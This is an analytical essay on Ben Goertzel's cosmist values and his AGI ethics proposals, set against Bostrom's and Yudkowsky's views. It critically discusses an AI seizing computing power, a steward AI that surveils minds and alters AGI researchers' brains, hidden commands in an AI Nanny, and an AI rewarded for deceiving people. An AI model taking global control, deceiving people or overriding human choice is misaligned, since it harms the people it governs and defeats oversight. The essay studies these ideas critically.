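Goertzel later made these ideas part of a general philosophy. He began *A Cosmist Manifesto* in mid-2009, intending to write a few pages of notes, and most of it first appeared as blog entries. He presented cosmism as a philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe, including one's own mind, the physical world and life with other people. He called it "practical" because it should help people decide how to live. He thought religions did this well and academic philosophy did not, but he expected religions to be of little use once people could upload their minds or talk to human-level AIs.

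Under cosmism, people should pursue joy, growth and freedom for themselves and all beings, keep trying to understand the universe better from a variety of perspectives, and treat every idea, belief and habit as open to revision. Presumably the three values are open to revision too.

Goertzel chose the name "cosmism" for lack of a better one. He thought "transhumanism" put too much emphasis on humans and "Singularitarianism" committed its followers to one class of futures. He traced cosmism to Russia in the mid-1800s. By his account, the best-known Russian cosmist was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who believed that colonising space would perfect the human race and make it immortal, and that even atoms were in some sense alive.

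Giulio Prisco, an Italian futurist who counts himself and Goertzel among the "neo-cosmists", also stresses the movement's religious side. In the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, Prisco (2024) described the librarian Nikolai Fedorov as one of the first to propose that science could bring the dead back to life. The manifesto's "Ten Cosmist Convictions", which Goertzel adapted from a list by Prisco, include a similar hope that people will eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". Other convictions are that intelligent life will steer the evolution of the cosmos, and that new ethical systems will emerge, based on spreading joy, growth and freedom and on principles no one can yet imagine. Prisco explained that "will" in these statements expresses an intention, so they are not claims that the universe guarantees these outcomes.

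The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, a friend and colleague of Goertzel's, had used "Cosmist" for someone who favours building superintelligent machines that might one day colonise the universe, and who sees the fate of one species on one planet as insignificant. Goertzel called this usage "generally harmonious" with his own, though not identical. Goertzel's cosmists want joy, growth and freedom for all beings, including humans, whereas de Garis's, under the definition Goertzel quotes, have no particular reason to care what happens to humanity.

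Goertzel (2010) listed 26 principles in *Some Cosmist Principles* in January 2010, and the finished book has 27. The 25th principle includes joy, growth and choice as three of the more critical values to keep in mind while people transform themselves and their world. Goertzel meant them as goals for other sentient beings and the cosmos, as well as for individuals.

Most of the earlier principles describe the universe. The first is panpsychism, the view that everything that exists has, in some meaningful sense, a form of awareness. Another is that patterns, once they exist, tend to continue much more than they would in a random universe. Goertzel calls this the "tendency to take habits", and it is close to what he called pattern-sympathy in 2004. He presents compassion as an aspect of this tendency, but in the list he doesn't derive joy, growth or choice from it or from any other principle.

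Another principle is that goals are generally best understood as tools for modelling what a system does, rather than as things the system has. On this view, saying that the universe aims at growth describes its behaviour but gives nobody a reason to promote growth.

Goertzel didn't expect wide agreement. In the blog draft, *What Is Cosmism?*, he suggested that perhaps nobody else accepted every principle. He also thought that sufficiently advanced minds might find cosmism about as silly as every other human philosophy, and he would be content if it had helped people through the transition. But joy, growth and choice are supposedly universal attractors, and if advanced minds do converge on them, they should find at least that part of cosmism sensible.

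### The argument from possibility

*Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)*, from 2011, was another attempt to find a basis for the three values outside human psychology. It defines growth and choice as mirror images. Growth turns present possibility into future actuality, and choice turns future possibility into present actuality. For example, a child who could learn chess, and later does, has grown. A player who imagines several possible positions and then makes a move has chosen, because the move makes one of those futures start to happen now. These definitions apply to any universe where some possibilities become real and others don't.

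But these definitions apply to far too much. If someone drops a match in a dry forest, the present possibility of a fire becomes a future actuality. By the 2011 definition, the fire is growth and the decision to drop the match is choice. Goertzel could reply that a burnt forest contains fewer patterns than a living one, but that reply relies on the earlier definition of growth. Possibilities become actual whenever anything happens, so the argument doesn't explain why an AI should want more of this.

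Goertzel gives no such derivation for joy, which he found the hardest value to connect to the basic workings of the universe. This is awkward because joy is the value people are most likely to consider good for its own sake.

### Evolution without joy

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) criticised what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will continue to lead in good directions because it has done so until now. Goertzel relies on the same record of past progress as evidence for will and joy.

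Bostrom's first objection was that the record may reflect luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it starts, before any creature is intelligent enough to wonder about its origins. On the remaining planets, intelligent creatures would all look back on a long history of success. Humans would see such a history whether progress was nearly inevitable or extremely unlikely, so they can't tell which it was just from seeing it. This is a serious problem for inferring a universal attractor from life on Earth.

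He gave more attention to a second objection, that even if progress had been inevitable so far, it could still turn bad. He described two futures in which life continues to become more complex. In one, people upload their minds to computers, make many copies, and learn to separate a mind into modules. Uploads can then pay specialised modules to handle arithmetic, language and eventually their personal decisions. More efficient competitors gradually displace uploads that insist on doing everything themselves. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

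In the other future, workers are still conscious but do only repetitive work. Humans enjoy humour, love, art and sport because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom saw no reason to be confident that this enjoyment will always be an advantage. He suggested that constant drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" might maximise fitness in future.

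He considered one reason to hope that play and art might survive. Some apparently useless behaviour persists because it is a signal that is hard to fake, as a peacock's tail is a sign of good health. But many such displays serve sexual selection, and uploads might not need them because they could reproduce by copying themselves. An auditor might also be able to inspect a mind directly, which would take fewer resources than judging it by its displays. And some displays are not worth preserving, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

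In both of Bostrom's futures, new patterns continue to multiply while joy largely or completely disappears. Both could therefore score well on growth, and competition could drive that growth while eliminating joy. Choice might seem to survive even in the unconscious society, because a decision module can model several possible futures, which is how Goertzel explained choice in 2006. Even if the universe does favour growth, then, it may not favour the other two values.

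A cosmist could answer that if everything has some form of awareness, a society of modules can't be entirely unconscious. This reply doesn't address the drudgery, and it doesn't show that the modules would have much joy. Goertzel himself assumed that humans have far more joy than rocks.

Bostrom also rejected the idea that winning an evolutionary contest makes the winner worthy. If a plague killed every mammal, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but that wouldn't make their victory good. Goertzel recommended harmony with the universe's tendencies, but Bostrom argued that people might have to take control of evolution, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. He thought only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could do this, because a smaller power that tried would lose out to its rivals.

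He didn't predict either future, and said he wanted to replace confidence with a more agnostic view. That view is enough to undermine Goertzel's claim about joy, which needs a positive reason to think that evolution will keep producing it.

### Whether what is common is also good

Even if joy, growth and choice were common throughout the universe, that alone would not make them good. Michael Wilson (2004) made a similar point about objective morality in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, a reply on SL4 to several people discussing Bostrom's essay. He argued that physics makes some outcomes more probable than others, but only agents, which exist at a much higher level, have desires. He called it a "layer confusion" to expect the structure of the universe itself to contain desires for those agents to follow. He allowed an exception if an intelligent being had designed the universe, but thought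 this only moved the problem back a step. In his account, whoever has the most relevant resources wins under physics alone, and morality exists to settle conflicts in some better way.

If astronomers discovered a thousand ancient civilisations and 900 of them had turned themselves into static bliss, static bliss would look very much like a universal attractor. Under Goertzel's rule, that would count in its favour, even though he had added growth to his principle specifically to avoid static bliss. He could still reject it, since the rule applies only when all else is equal, but he would be relying on the personal judgement he started with. He accepted that some attractors may be bad, and mentioned the possibility of an AI that seizes all the computing power it can find and is hard to stop once it starts. He thought few AIs would start out near that state.

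People also disagree about what the universe favours. Effective accelerationism is a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible and, in Prisco's account, believes this reflects "the will of the universe". Its founders appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, under which a closed system moves towards disorder, and to theories in which pockets of order, such as living things, speed this up. Goertzel saw a universe that tends towards richer patterns and more joy, whereas on the thermodynamic view order is a means to faster disorder and joy has no special place. Prisco wanted a version "with a human face", and argued that the universe can't be completely indifferent to people because they are part of it. But this shows only that people care about people, not that the rest of the universe does.

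Facts about the universe can still help in choosing values, in a more limited way. Rafal Smigrodzki (2004), in *RE: Ethical theories*, rejected objective ethics but thought it useful to study how the wills of sentient beings interact with the physical world. This would let people discard pleasant ideals that can't come true, such as giving unlimited resources to everyone who asks. Harmony with the universe makes sense as this kind of test, since there is little point in giving an AI a goal that nothing could achieve. But many values would pass the test, including terrible ones.

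Compassion raises a further difficulty because not all possible minds share it, and even some humans have very little. Goertzel's evolutionary argument may not apply to an engineered AI. It fails most clearly if one AI gains control before it has any equals, because nobody could reward or punish it. His argument works better if many AIs improve gradually alongside one another.

Goertzel later put the claim in a form that doesn't require every mind to share the same values. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, discussed whether some goals, such as turning everything into paperclips, are more stupid than others. Goertzel felt that the paperclip goal was "out of harmony with the Cosmos", meaning that an intelligence evolving in close coordination with the rest of the universe would be very unlikely to arrive at it. He said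 this was an intuition and that he didn't have a precise definition. In this version, a paperclip-maximising AI is possible but improbable. Its probability would depend on whether its builders let it develop in that way or simply gave it the goal, and on whether its goals lasted as it rewrote itself.

### Recent versions

Goertzel has continued to defend this optimism. In October 2025 he published *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*. By June 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, had posted an announcement of a talk by Goertzel on decentralised AGI. The announcement described the aim as AGI that advances "joy, growth, and choice for all", almost the same words as the 2004 principle.

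He also has a newer reason for optimism, which he discussed in The Trajectory's interview *The Primordial Soup of AGI Minds*. He believes that cooperation among diverse, decentralised AGI systems may outcompete centralised, adversarial ones. This is easier to test than harmony with the universe, because researchers can let AI systems compete under various conditions and see which kinds do best. But even if cooperative systems win, they may not feel joy. The modules in Bostrom's unconscious society also cooperate, and they replace whole minds partly because they cooperate so well.

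## How the values were to be built into an AI, and who would decide

Goertzel hoped that the universe favoured joy, growth and choice, but he didn't expect an AI to pick up these values without help. The second half of his February 2004 essay is a practical plan for building them into an AI, with a fallback in case self-improving AI looked too dangerous to build.

Goertzel concentrated on AGI because he expected other powerful technologies to lead to it. Engineers who could build things atom by atom would make far better computers, and biologists who understood the brain in detail could copy it in software and then improve the copy. He also worried about leaving these technologies in human hands, since a moderately intelligent person might eventually be able to destroy all life on Earth. He doubted that people would give up technologies they liked, or that education could cure them of violence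 and paranoia. Altering their brains might work, but many would refuse. A small group could build an AGI, however, and it would affect everyone whether they approved or not. Goertzel counted this as a practical advantage, but it also gives that group enormous power over everyone else.

### Teaching the values and designing them in

Goertzel wanted to combine two methods, the first of which was teaching. Programmers would write some principles directly into the system and then raise it somewhat like a child, setting an example and scolding it when it behaved badly. Unlike parents, they could also inspect its "brain" and change it.

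Goertzel thought a young AI couldn't learn from abstract principles alone, so its teachers would need a specific ethical system consistent with them. For example, they might teach it to ask before borrowing something instead of telling it to maximise choice. But he expected specific ethical systems to disappear in a Transcension, so the AI would have to learn the general principle behind its lessons and keep it after dropping the specific rules. The same lessons can fit many principles, so an AI that asks before borrowing may have learned to respect other people's choices, or only to avoid a scolding. Examining its internals would show which it had learned only if the teachers knew how respect for choice was represented there.

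The second method was to design the AI so that any other principle would seem "profoundly unnatural" to it. Goertzel thought Novamente already suited this method. He regarded choice as part of its design because its many software agents made their own choices, within limits set by the whole system. To add growth, programmers could reward the system's concept-forming processes for producing concepts with a lot of new pattern compared with existing ones. To add joy, they could reward concepts that the system tended to feel good thinking about. They could similarly steer its logical reasoning towards surprising relationships and those it expected to accompany its own happiness. The values would then influence many of the system's operations, as well as appearing in its list of goals.

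### Does a mind made of free agents respect other minds?

Giving a program's internal agents freedom doesn't obviously lead the program to respect anyone outside it. A company can let every department run itself and still bully its suppliers. Novamente's design let agents act semi-independently as a way to produce intelligence, but the system still set limits on them. If it treated people the same way, it might let them choose only while their choices were useful to it.

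The rewards have a similar gap, because they depend on the system's own concepts and feelings, while Voluntary Joyous Growth concerns joy and growth throughout the universe. An ingenious plan for deceiving people could contain plenty of new pattern, and a system that enjoyed ingenuity would feel good thinking about it. Both rewards would then encourage the plan. The designers would also have to make the system's feelings depend on how other beings were doing.

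Goertzel proposed turning the system's attention outwards with a Universal Mind Simulator, an AI whose sub-units would study and simulate other minds in the universe. An AI can't spread joy or respect choices without knowing what others enjoy and want, and he thought Novamente could be configured to gather this information. He also believed this structure would incline the AI to respect the minds it studied. That doesn't follow, because understanding people is as useful for swindling them as for helping them. Goertzel called this vision "AI Buddha" and found it more appealing than the fallback, but riskier.

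Goertzel argued that designers could build joy, growth and choice into an AI's workings quite naturally, but that it was "almost absurd" to imagine building in "Be nice to humans". His later work suggests otherwise. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) described a possible component for OpenCog, the open-source AGI system they were then developing, that would act like mirror neurons, which some scientists associate with empathy. When someone nearby was upset, the component would direct the system's attention to a representation of that person's emotional state. If the designers also made other people's distress unpleasant for the system, they would have built something quite close to niceness into its architecture.

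### The Singularity Steward

The fallback was the Singularity Steward, or "AI Big Brother", an AI that would keep human life roughly as it is while reducing disease and hunger. Goertzel wanted it to be a bit smarter than humans and to depend on them for its survival. It would not want to become more intelligent unless something like an alien invasion threatened it. He thought it would be much easier to engineer than an AI that could guide humanity through a Transcension, because its goals wouldn't have to survive repeated self-modification.

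The steward would analyse huge amounts of surveillance data to find people plotting against the established order or working on dangerous technology. Goertzel imagined that it might eventually scan every human brain in real time for murderous thoughts and thoughts about self-modifying AI. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of AGI researchers who were determined to start the Singularity according to their own theories. He wrote that this might still be the best option if the alternative was a dangerous and badly planned Singularity.

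In return, people might get something like a utopia, with cheap power and food. They could live in small city-states among others who shared their tastes, and growth could continue in safe fields such as mathematics, music and art. Goertzel compared this future with Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which robots place infinite value on human happiness and none on human will. He thought a steward could avoid this flaw by valuing free will at least as much as happiness and interfering only when a choice might endanger the species. But reading everyone's thoughts is itself constant interference, even if the steward acts against only a few people. Goertzel admitted that the idea clashed with his own values.

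The steward could also do careful research with selected human scientists. Its control code would permit a move towards a Transcension only if the steward and the vast majority of humans agreed. This is the clearest protection for human choice in the 2004 plan, although the steward option would also restrict choice the most in the meantime.

Goertzel worried more about politics than engineering. He thought a steward would most likely be built by a power bloc that wanted to use it for its own ends. He saw two ways to avoid this. The world's political systems could become more rational and ethical, or a fairly small group with good intentions could build the steward first, perhaps within the United Nations or a national government.

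### Joining the steward to a global brain

To improve the political systems, Goertzel turned to the "global brain", the idea that people and computers connected by networks might together form a higher level of intelligence. He had introduced the word "mindplex" for this kind of mind in *Mindplexes* (2003). A mindplex consists of several intelligent systems that each have their own consciousness and control but exchange so much information that they also form one larger mind.

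In the version Goertzel proposed for the steward, an AGI would collect the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into deeper ones and send these back, then repeat the process with the new thoughts people had in response. This system would merge people's ideas, while the Universal Mind Simulator was meant to model each mind individually. Goertzel thought one AI could do both. The combined system would promote Voluntary Joyous Growth while preventing a premature Transcension. He hoped it would also help people create the rational and ethical institutions they had never managed to create by themselves.

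The steward would learn much more about what people want this way, but their agreement would protect them less. A steward that selects and rewrites the ideas people receive can influence whether they agree to a Transcension. Their consent would be much better evidence that the plan was acceptable if the steward had no part in forming their opinions.

### Winning people over

Goertzel thought public agreement mattered for practical reasons, even if the aim was a full Transcension. He argued that a less ambitious version of a goal may be better to pursue if many more people would accept it, because it is more likely to succeed. He compared a Transcension based on Voluntary Joyous Growth with one that also made every possible effort to let people keep living on Earth as they do now, if they wished.

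Suppose the first has a 10% chance of success and would be worth 100, while the second has a 30% chance and would be worth 90, because some resources would go to preserving the old way of life. If failure is worth nothing, the expected values are 10 and 27, so the second is the better aim. With these chances, it would remain better as long as it was worth more than a third as much as the first.

Goertzel didn't expect even the second version to be popular. He pointed out that the US government banned hallucinogens and many kinds of stem cell research, and that Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them, had faced many lawsuits. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee people their old way of life after a Transcension. If not, he saw three options:

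1. Lie, and tell people they have the guarantee.
2. Try to persuade them that the rewards justify the risk, given the other dangers they face.
3. Launch the Transcension against most people's will.

Goertzel chose persuasion because he valued choice. The argument from acceptability doesn't justify this choice by itself. Public support depends on what people believe, so a convincing lie might raise the chance of success to 30% without using any resources to preserve the old way of life. The expected value would then be 30, higher than for the honest version. The lie is ruled out only if deceiving people counts as a serious loss of choice. It should, since people can't meaningfully agree to a risk they don't know about.

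Goertzel was optimistic about persuasion because people have eventually accepted nearly all technologies, often after some scepticism. But people who dislike a new technology can usually avoid at least some of its effects and see how it works out for others first, and they could do neither with a Transcension. He wrote that persuading the majority would satisfy democracy, but if 70% of people agreed, the project would still impose the risk on the other 30%. His list also leaves out the option of not launching, although the steward was designed to make that possible.

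### The five-step plan

Goertzel ended the essay with a plan that put off the choice between the two kinds of AI:

1. Research AI below the human level, and other Transcension technologies, as quickly and carefully as possible.
2. Present the results to humanity, and educate people so that as many as possible can make an informed judgement.
3. If self-modifying AGI then looks too dangerous, build a Singularity Steward, quite possibly joined to a global brain, and continue the research very slowly.
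4. If the danger looks acceptable compared with other dangers, create AGIs as fast as possible, teach them the chosen ethical system and build the chosen principles into their architecture.
5. In either case, "Hope for the best!"

The decision comes between the second and third steps. Evidence that self-modifying AIs often turn into megalomaniacs would favour the steward. Experiments on simple systems could also test Goertzel's belief that abstract values outlast specific rules. He conceded that such experiments would be of limited use, because a Transcension makes earlier knowledge obsolete. People would therefore have to judge very powerful AIs by the behaviour of weak ones, and do so fairly soon, because he feared that others would develop nanotechnology or radical genetic engineering first.

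Goertzel was much less clear about who would decide. The plan lets educated people "weigh in", but doesn't specify how to count their views or what happens if they disagree. It doesn't require Voluntary Joyous Growth, though he hoped others would come to favour it. Bill Hibbard wanted an American-style democratic process to settle such questions. Goertzel wasn't sure this was best, but he preferred the "collective wisdom and feeling" of a broad group to a decision by one person or a tiny team. He left the details for another essay. Their absence is a serious omission in a plan that values choice, particularly since he was also willing to let a fairly small group build the steward.

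### From steward to AI Nanny

By September 2011, Goertzel had reluctantly become more favourable to the fallback. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) described it in more detail and gave it a gentler name, the AI Nanny. It would control a vast number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its programmers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly becoming much more intelligent, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

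The AI Nanny is named for the way a nanny looks after children until they grow up and then leaves. Goertzel compared the Nanny to government, which he also found offensive but necessary. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a paper on the same proposal in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, allowed for two designs, one that delays the Singularity and one that prevents it forever. In the 2011 article, he had called a permanent or very long ban on new technologies undesirable.

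The three proposals also differ over when the AI should let humanity go ahead. The 2004 proposal required the steward and the vast majority of humans to agree, and it is the only one that clearly gives ordinary people a veto. The 2011 proposal set a fixed term of 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. If people found a safe way to create a superintelligent AI after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and if they still hadn't found one after 200, they could launch the Nanny again. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the AI to release control once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough. This makes more sense than a fixed date, but someone has to judge when they do, and the Nanny would have the power to overrule anyone who disagreed with it.

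Goertzel's case for the Nanny depended heavily on the Nanny being much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. But according to LessWrong's short reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. In the discussion thread *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, one commenter raised much the same objection, and another replied that a nanny's limited job might make it easier to build.

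The Nanny's limited job helps with stability, because its goals don't need to survive a huge increase in intelligence. It helps less with getting the goals right, since the Nanny would still have to interpret ideas such as "dangerous technology" correctly while controlling the world. Goertzel proposed a goal of being open-minded about whether it had misunderstood its other goals, but admitted that it might misunderstand this one too. In 2004 the steward was to be only a bit smarter than humans, but by 2011 he suggested that the Nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. *First human upload as AI Nanny*, a later paper, objects that such an AI is "still superintelligent and not easy to control", and explores simpler forms that would differ less from humans.

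Goertzel acknowledged that installing an AI Nanny would require either that the most powerful governments cooperate to an unusual degree or that one group act without anyone's permission. An open and democratic project would make it harder for the developers to add a secret command that made the Nanny obey only them. Goertzel answered only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took power, when nobody could undo the mistake.

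### Nine proposals and a blend of human values

Goertzel and his 2012 co-author Joel Pitt, a colleague from Novamente's company, thought nobody could guarantee that an advanced AGI would be friendly, but they offered nine ways to improve the odds. They described a Friendly AI as one that promotes human joy and growth, individually and collectively, while respecting human choice. These are the same three values as in 2004, but applied to humans rather than to the whole universe.

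Several of the proposals involve teaching the AI its values. Human players would raise AI characters in a virtual world, rewarding or reproaching them and explaining why. The AI would learn to share with its peers before anyone taught it about justice, and it would watch whether its teachers followed their own rules. It would also have explicit top goals, including one to understand those goals better, and would work out smaller goals from them. Goertzel and Pitt preferred explicit goals to copying human motivation, because people often drop their goals or misunderstand what they are pursuing.

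OpenCog was far from this in practice. Its characters had drives such as maintaining energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt said they hadn't chosen the social drives specifically to promote friendliness and were mainly studying how the drives interacted. This was a reasonable place to start, but it provided little evidence about whether an AI could learn to value other beings' joy, growth and choice.

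Goertzel and Pitt wanted to use the internet to find values that humanity could share, and to make these the top goals of a powerful AGI. They called these shared values Coherent Blended Volition. People with opposing views would explore possible futures together in detail, as groups had done in South Africa to help end apartheid peacefully, until they found something new that kept enough of what mattered to each side, rather than an average of their views. Yudkowsky had suggested that software should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to do this work themselves, and didn't assume that human wishes would converge without it.

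This is a much better answer to the question of who decides than the 2004 plan had, although getting billions of people through such discussions would be extremely hard. Humanity might also not choose joy, growth and choice. Many people would want obedience to God in the blend, for example, and Goertzel had written in 2004 that he felt responsible for keeping belief in God out of AGIs. For the process to really decide, he would have to accept the blend, even if that meant giving up some of his own values.

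The authors also proposed that an AGI should improve itself slowly at first, consulting humans and other AGIs along the way. A community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that went wrong, but not one that suddenly became far more powerful than the rest. The authors thought governments were very unlikely to ban AGI, because countries that kept developing it would gain an economic advantage and nobody could define exactly which programs to forbid.

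Goertzel and Pitt concluded that serious work on AGI should start early, because turning the same ideas into working systems would take longer on the slower computers of 2012 than on later ones. That would leave more time for ethical theory to keep up. This reasoning is plausible for a project that stops to learn. But OpenCog was open source, so anyone in more of a hurry could use its results too. They imagined one team using the code to build a Nanny while a rival team used a different version to launch a Singularity.

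### Beneficial general intelligence

In November 2023 Goertzel published *A Beneficial AGI Manifesto*, in which he said he was working to bring about "Beneficial General Intelligence" sooner rather than later and urged readers to do the same. The first summit on the subject began in Panama City in late February 2024. SingularityNET, the decentralised AI organisation that Goertzel heads, held another in Istanbul in October 2025. Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025) listed the alignment problem, decentralised governance and human flourishing among the topics.

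That month, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel described how he was trying to make AGI beneficial. His team was building Hyperon, a system designed for self-understanding, deep reflection and moral agency. He wanted early AGIs to work in education, healthcare and science so they would learn good values by doing useful things. As in 2004, he relied on both design and experience, and he again said nothing could guarantee a good result. He didn't name joy, growth and choice in this essay, but the announcement of his talk on decentralised AGI, online by June 2026, still gave them as the aim.

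Goertzel now expected people to start AGIs off with "some version of human value system" and the purpose of serving at least some humans. In 2004 he had wanted to start with principles more abstract than human values. The newer description is probably closer to how developers would build an AGI, but "at least some humans" leaves open whose values the AGI would receive and whom it would serve.

Goertzel wanted to spread control of AGI widely. If thousands or millions of different people helped to develop and govern it, he argued, it would be less likely to adopt anyone's narrow or destructive goals. Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, called this position "decentralized acceleration". It is almost the opposite of the Nanny, which would have put the whole world under one AI. Goertzel now counted control by a small elite among the main dangers.

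Decentralisation fits the value of choice well, at least for the people who take part, but like Novamente's free agents, it doesn't ensure that the system will respect anyone outside it. It also makes the 2004 plan's decision point much harder to use. If the research showed that self-modifying AGI was too dangerous, a majority of those involved could vote to stop, but any group with its own copy of the system could carry on.

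## The rival proposals of the time: humane values, pure happiness, accepted rules and preservation

Any group with its own copy of an AGI could also give it different values, and people on SL4 suggested many. When Goertzel wrote the February 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wanted AI to be humane, Metaqualia argued for positive experience alone, and Rafal Smigrodzki was looking for rules that minds would accept. Philip Sutton, who reviewed an early version of the essay, wanted to preserve what already exists. Goertzel worked out much of his position by arguing with them.

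### What humans wish they were

Yudkowsky didn't want the future to depend on whether a few programmers had sound moral opinions. In his 2001 text, he described a perfect Friendly AI before considering how anyone might build one. It would act well even if one of its programmers was mistaken about what that meant, and a "truly perfect" one would act well even if all of them were mistaken. If a later researcher worked out a better philosophy of Friendliness, the AI would redesign itself to match.

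He illustrated part of this with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both treat it as a moral issue, but ultimately want fewer people to die in accidents. An AI that copied the opinions of Dexter programmers would keep traffic on the right even if driving on the left caused fewer deaths, but one that understood why the programmers held those opinions could find out which side was safer and direct the cars there.

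Real moral disputes are rarely this simple, and Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't think of an interesting one that people argue entirely in these terms. People also choose between moralities as they grow up, using criteria such as consistency and freedom from bias. A perfect AI would have to be good at this too. In the essay, Goertzel described the part of the design meant to help with this, a "shaper network" of causes inside the AI that would produce its top goals, with altruism prominent among them.

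Yudkowsky used the word "humaneness" for the direction in which an AI should develop human morality. He pointed out that Hitler, though a monster, was human, and that people admire Gandhi for being humane. Human nature includes empathy and a sense of fairness, but also tribalism. An AI that preserved human nature unchanged would keep the tribalism, while a humane one would build on compassion, humour, curiosity and the wish to be a better person, which leaves room for moral progress. The proposal should appeal to anyone who fears that very abstract values would leave humans out, because its standard comes from humans.

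### Goertzel's case against "Humane AI"

In an email to SL4 on 2 February 2004, Goertzel called the Friendly AI ethic "reasonably good" and basically compatible with Joyous Growth. He wanted an AI to have both, with Joyous Growth as the deeper principle. He was more critical in the essay he finished two weeks later.

Yudkowsky read a draft and told Goertzel that its summary of his theory didn't do it justice. They discussed it further, but Goertzel still wasn't certain he understood the theory. He therefore criticised a reconstruction he called "Humane AI", which he believed was similar, and acknowledged that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI might solve some of the problems he found. His objections therefore don't necessarily apply to what Yudkowsky had proposed.

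A Humane AI would accept an ethical system to the extent that the system is humane, which Goertzel measured by how good people would, on average, judge it after careful thought and discussion. He doubted that this measure would give a single answer, because people's wishes differ and someone has to choose how to combine them.

For example, suppose ten people rate two ethical systems from 0 to 10. Six of them give system A a 10 and four give it 0, while all ten give system B a 5. System A has the higher average, 6 to 5, and would also win a vote. But if the aim is to avoid a system that some people find intolerable, system B is better. The idea of humaneness doesn't determine which method to use.

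Goertzel also disliked some of what people might agree on. Most humans believe in God and think it good that they do. This makes the belief humane by his definition, because it is part of both what humans are and what they wish to be. He thought the belief had valuable spiritual intuitions at its core, but that nearly all ethical systems containing it had done overwhelming harm. He considered it his duty to keep the belief out of AGIs unless someone showed that other valuable things depended on it.

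Goertzel conceded that it might seem "bizarrely egomaniacal" to judge most of humanity wrong, and answered that most people had once approved of slavery. This shows that a majority can be badly wrong, but not that he was right about God. A believer could use the same example to argue for keeping atheism out of AGIs.

One way around the problem is to ask what people would wish they were if they were wiser. Goertzel replied that defining "wiser" requires an ethical standard beyond what humans are or wish to be. An AGI might lead humanity through the necessary discussion, but it would need its own goals meanwhile. If it started with most humans' current beliefs, it would believe in God. Goertzel hypothesized that an AGI that started with Voluntary Joyous Growth would be a better guide to wisdom, and even to humaneness.

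He added that such an AGI would create a Humane AI anyway if doing so made humans happier, helped them grow and was what they chose. This argument leaves out a condition. Voluntary Joyous Growth covers the whole universe, so the AGI would also have to conclude that no other use of the same resources would be better.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky had a new version of his theory within about three months. On 27 May 2004 Metaqualia posted to SL4 a chat in which Yudkowsky explained that people can't transfer goals they don't know into an AI. If programmers train a young AI to produce smiling humans, it may do sensible things that make people happy, but after it has improved itself, the same goal may lead it to cover the universe with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky wanted the AI's goal to refer to whatever human brains contain, and the AI to stop extrapolating when its predictions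 became too chaotic. Metaqualia, who paraphrased the chat line by line, asked why anyone had to label this "beyond human comprehension". Yudkowsky's plan included waiting for humans to grow up, and Metaqualia's paraphrase added that they would also blow themselves up.

The full proposal is in Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. It distinguishes a person's decision from their "volition", what they would want under better conditions. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

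The AI would make such estimates for all of humanity, predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". The wish to be a better person brings humaneness into the calculation. For example, if Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the murder isn't part of his volition.

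Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust a prediction:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred will reject the banana if he gets one and complain if he doesn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person Fred is now.

The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. For example, if people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the wishes were too chaotic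 to predict, the project should fail visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky intended all this as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out from humanity what should replace it. The answer might be another AI, a constitution or nothing. Two days after writing the first version, he decided that his rules for weighing agreement could make the procedure too hard to replace, and he no longer considered them essential. He left the correction in the text and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

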